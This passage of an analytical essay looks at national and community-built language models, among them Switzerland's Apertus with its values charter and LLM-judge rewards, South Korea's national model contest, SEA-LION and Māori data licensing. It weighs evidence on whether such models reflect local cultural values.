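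The team then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. On average, 97.3% of those who took a side agreed, or 90.8% of all respondents when those who answered neutrally are included. Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as evidence that the charter reflects shared Swiss values. However, they surveyed nobody outside Switzerland, and people in other countries, such as Canada, would probably also want a chatbot to be accurate. The residents ranked the article on facts and sound reasoning as the most important. They ranked the article on collective decisions, which contains the Swiss clauses quoted above, among the least important.

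To train Apertus on the charter, the team needed something to judge its answers, and chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Qwen read the charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The score was the average rating weighted by Qwen's own probabilities,

score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 9·p(9),

so an even split between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. The team had Qwen compare the five best answers again in pairs. They then turned the results into a reward by comparing each answer with ten that Apertus had written to the same prompt:

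reward = (number of the ten that score no higher) / 10.

An answer can therefore earn the full reward by being the best of a poor set. The team tested the judge on answers that Qwen had rewritten to be progressively worse. The test shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it interprets "consensus" as a Swiss voter would. For uncontroversial subjects, the rewards came from a model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. A country that trains its own base model may therefore still rely on foreign models to interpret its values.

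According to Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, though weaknesses on important tasks still limit its competitiveness. Qwen models have had many times as many downloads in a single month. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, reports that a fine-tuned version does in-house translation in Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. As Anchisi (2026) explains in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, this gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real use.

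### South Korea's competition

South Korea's programme is a contest between companies. Its government named five teams in mid-2025 and supports the contestants with advanced Nvidia chips, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*. Four teams took part in the second round, including Motif, a startup that wasn't among the original five. In August 2026 the science ministry eliminated one of them. These are the scores, as reported by 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*:

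| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated from a national AI model project despite having the best benchmark results. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international ranking of ability, while its rivals scored between 31 and 37. Motif lost mainly because of the marks users gave it, and it filed an objection.

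The ministry evidently cared about more than ability. But professional users of AI could award 15 of the 25 user points and ordinary citizens only 10, and the published scores don't include a separate mark for Korean values or customs. Users may simply have found Motif's model less convenient.

The surviving companies also talk mostly about performance and reach. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that LG says it wants to compete with the world's leading models, and that Upstage plans to put its model into the Korean web portal Daum and add other Asian languages. SK Telecom's entry has 688 billion parameters. The ministry is due to choose two finalists at the end of 2026, according to 헤럴드경제's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). The programme could well make Korea less dependent on foreign companies without making the values expressed by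 the available models any more diverse.

### Adapting a foreign model

Most countries can't afford a 688-billion-parameter model. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained the first version of SEA-LION itself and built later versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Chae and colleagues cite AI Singapore's claim that SEA-LION embeds Southeast Asian cultural knowledge.

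Changing base models lets a small team benefit from each improvement in other companies' models, as long as it keeps its own training data. But each change brings in a different maker's leanings, some of which can survive a lot of fine-tuning. A version of SEA-LION built on Qwen might need tests for political refusals that one built on Gemma wouldn't, so results for one version are weak evidence about the next.

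Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates, pools the resources of partners across Latin America. This spreads the cost, but someone still has to decide what to do when the partners' populations disagree, for instance about abortion. BigScience and Aya had volunteers from even more countries. A regional model could give one compromise answer everywhere, which might suit nobody, or give different answers to users in different countries. Giving different answers is closer to what people usually mean by local values, but it requires data from each country, not just more Spanish text.

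### Communities that control the data

Te Hiku Media is the Māori broadcaster whose speech models Mozilla praises. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori word for guardianship, and treats the broadcaster as the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. The community's values are expressed in the licence's rules about who may use the data and for what, rather than in the speech models' output. A community that wanted a chatbot to answer in keeping with Māori values would need a different dataset, but it could protect that dataset with the same kind of licence.

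Masakhane, the African-language research network, is best known for datasets and tests that other people can use. These give it influence over more models than it could build itself, but no say over what those models express. The Apertus team, for example, says it included many African languages that no open model had covered before, and it has published sets of African example answers and preferences. But a charter written in Switzerland sets out how Apertus should treat controversial questions.

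### Fluency, knowledge and values

Chae and colleagues tested most directly whether home-grown models suit their home countries. They gave ten models from 2024 between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Fifteen native speakers, who didn't know which model had written each answer, then rated answers to questions about local customs from 1 to 5, with separate scores for fluency and cultural fit.

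| Language and model | Exam (%) | Fluency | Cultural fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean: GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 87.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Korean: HyperClovaX (Naver, Korea) | 71.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Korean: Exaone 3 7.8B (LG, Korea) | 44.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Korean: Qwen2 7B (Alibaba) | 42.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Thai: Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 47.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Thai: Typhoon, built on Llama 3 8B | 45.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Norwegian: Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 62.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
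| Norwegian: Nordic-Llama3, built on Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

GPT-4o beat every local model on the exams except in Chinese, where Qwen2 72B scored 85.3% and GPT-4o 81.7%. Among small models, LG's did better in Korean than Alibaba's, so local training may well help when models are about the same size.

The Thai results show why fluency should be scored separately from cultural fit. Typhoon, which was built on Meta's Llama 3, wrote much more fluent Thai than Llama 3 did, but raters thought its answers fitted Thai culture slightly less well. Someone who judged the two models by their grammar would probably have thought Typhoon was the better fit.

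The differences in cultural fit are less reliable than they look. When the researchers asked the models to continue a passage from a Korean novel, the order reversed: HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o scored 4.3. All the Korean scores in that test are whole numbers or thirds, which suggests that they are averages from three raters. If so, the models' totals were 14 and 13, a difference of one point from one person. The Thai scores probably come from only two people.

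Even with more raters, the test would measure knowledge of customs more than agreement with them. One question, for example, was about how business travellers should behave in Thailand. A model can explain Thai etiquette correctly and still advise a Thai teenager to put personal ambition before family.

Apertus's own results show a similar split between language and knowledge. It translated standard Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, into German better than Llama 3.3, scoring 44.7 against 35.6 on BLEU. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. But on SwitzerlandQA, a test of Swiss regional knowledge that the Apertus team wrote, the large Apertus scored 67.2% and Llama 74.3%. The small version scored 63.1%, beating Meta's and Alibaba's models of its size, which scored 60.0% and 60.7%. None of the benchmarks compares the model's opinions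 with those of Swiss people.

The best evidence about opinions comes from China, because it has many home-grown models. Haslett and colleagues found that even Chinese models' moral answers were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. By contrast, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) finds that models reflect the values of the country that developed them, and that changing the language of the question generally makes no significant difference. It compares American and Chinese models' responses to statements from real debates, using machine-made labels for Hofstede's cultural dimensions (a set of scales, such as individualism, for comparing countries).

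Both results could be right if debates raise more political subjects than the moral surveys did. But on personal morality, Haslett and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they compared models with people on the same questions. A result based on automatic labels also depends on how well the labelling software works for each culture.

Training only on local text may not solve the problem either. Naous and colleagues (2024), cited by Chae and colleagues, found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic.

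A better test of Apertus would ask it questions that Swiss voters have already answered, then ask the same questions of the model before its charter training and of a foreign model of similar size. If the charter works, Apertus's answers should be the closest to the voters' in German, French and Italian. Researchers would also need to test the foreign model with the charter in its instructions, since that takes little effort and might work just as well.

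### A government's values or a people's

Critics can object that a national model will express the values of whoever runs the country, or of the experts it hires. The Swiss charter partly supports this objection. Researchers wrote it before consulting residents, who could only approve or reject its articles. A Swiss climate activist or libertarian might reasonably disagree with its preference for gradual change, even though that preference sounds neutral. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to open the charter to wider participation.

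Defenders can reply that every chatbot expresses some organisation's choices, and that Switzerland published its own. Anyone can read the clause about abrupt change, object to it, and retrain the model without it, which isn't possible with the unwritten preferences of a company's raters. This reply is good for Apertus but much weaker where the state can punish a developer for its model's answers, as in China, because publishing a rule doesn't help citizens who aren't allowed to criticise it.

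A country's own model can add to the diversity of values worldwide while narrowing the range of views its citizens see. For example, a Chinese model that repeats official positions adds a perspective for users in Brazil, but users in Beijing mostly get views they already find in their newspapers. People's freedom to choose other models therefore matters as much as the views the national model expresses.

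### Whether local models last

The other objection is that general models improve too quickly for local ones to matter. When the large version of Apertus was released, an older Llama model was already better at answering questions about Switzerland. Motif's case suggests that users care about more than ability, but Motif was competing against other Korean models rather than ChatGPT.

Local builders keep some advantages even when a foreign model is better. A portal such as Daum can put a model in front of people who would never choose one. A public office may prefer a weaker model whose data it can inspect, particularly for routine work such as translation. A local project's data can also remain useful after its model is replaced. The Romansh umbrella organisation says its translation system helped Apertus improve in the language (*Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische*, 2026). Foreign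 companies can use Apertus's published Romansh data too, so the local project may help improve the general models that overtake it.

Supporters can also cite Hugging Face's finding that models are typically used most in the region where they are made. But this doesn't show which models most people in a region use. Apertus could get most of its downloads from Switzerland even if most Swiss people used ChatGPT. The finding also doesn't show that people chose a model for its values, because a local company may be easier to deal with.

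These advantages help a local model find users, but they do little to shape its values if it was trained mainly to be fluent and pass exams. The charter costs less to maintain than the model. The Swiss could apply it to a newer base model every year, as Singapore does with its own data, but they would then have to check how much of the outlook of the new base model's maker remained.
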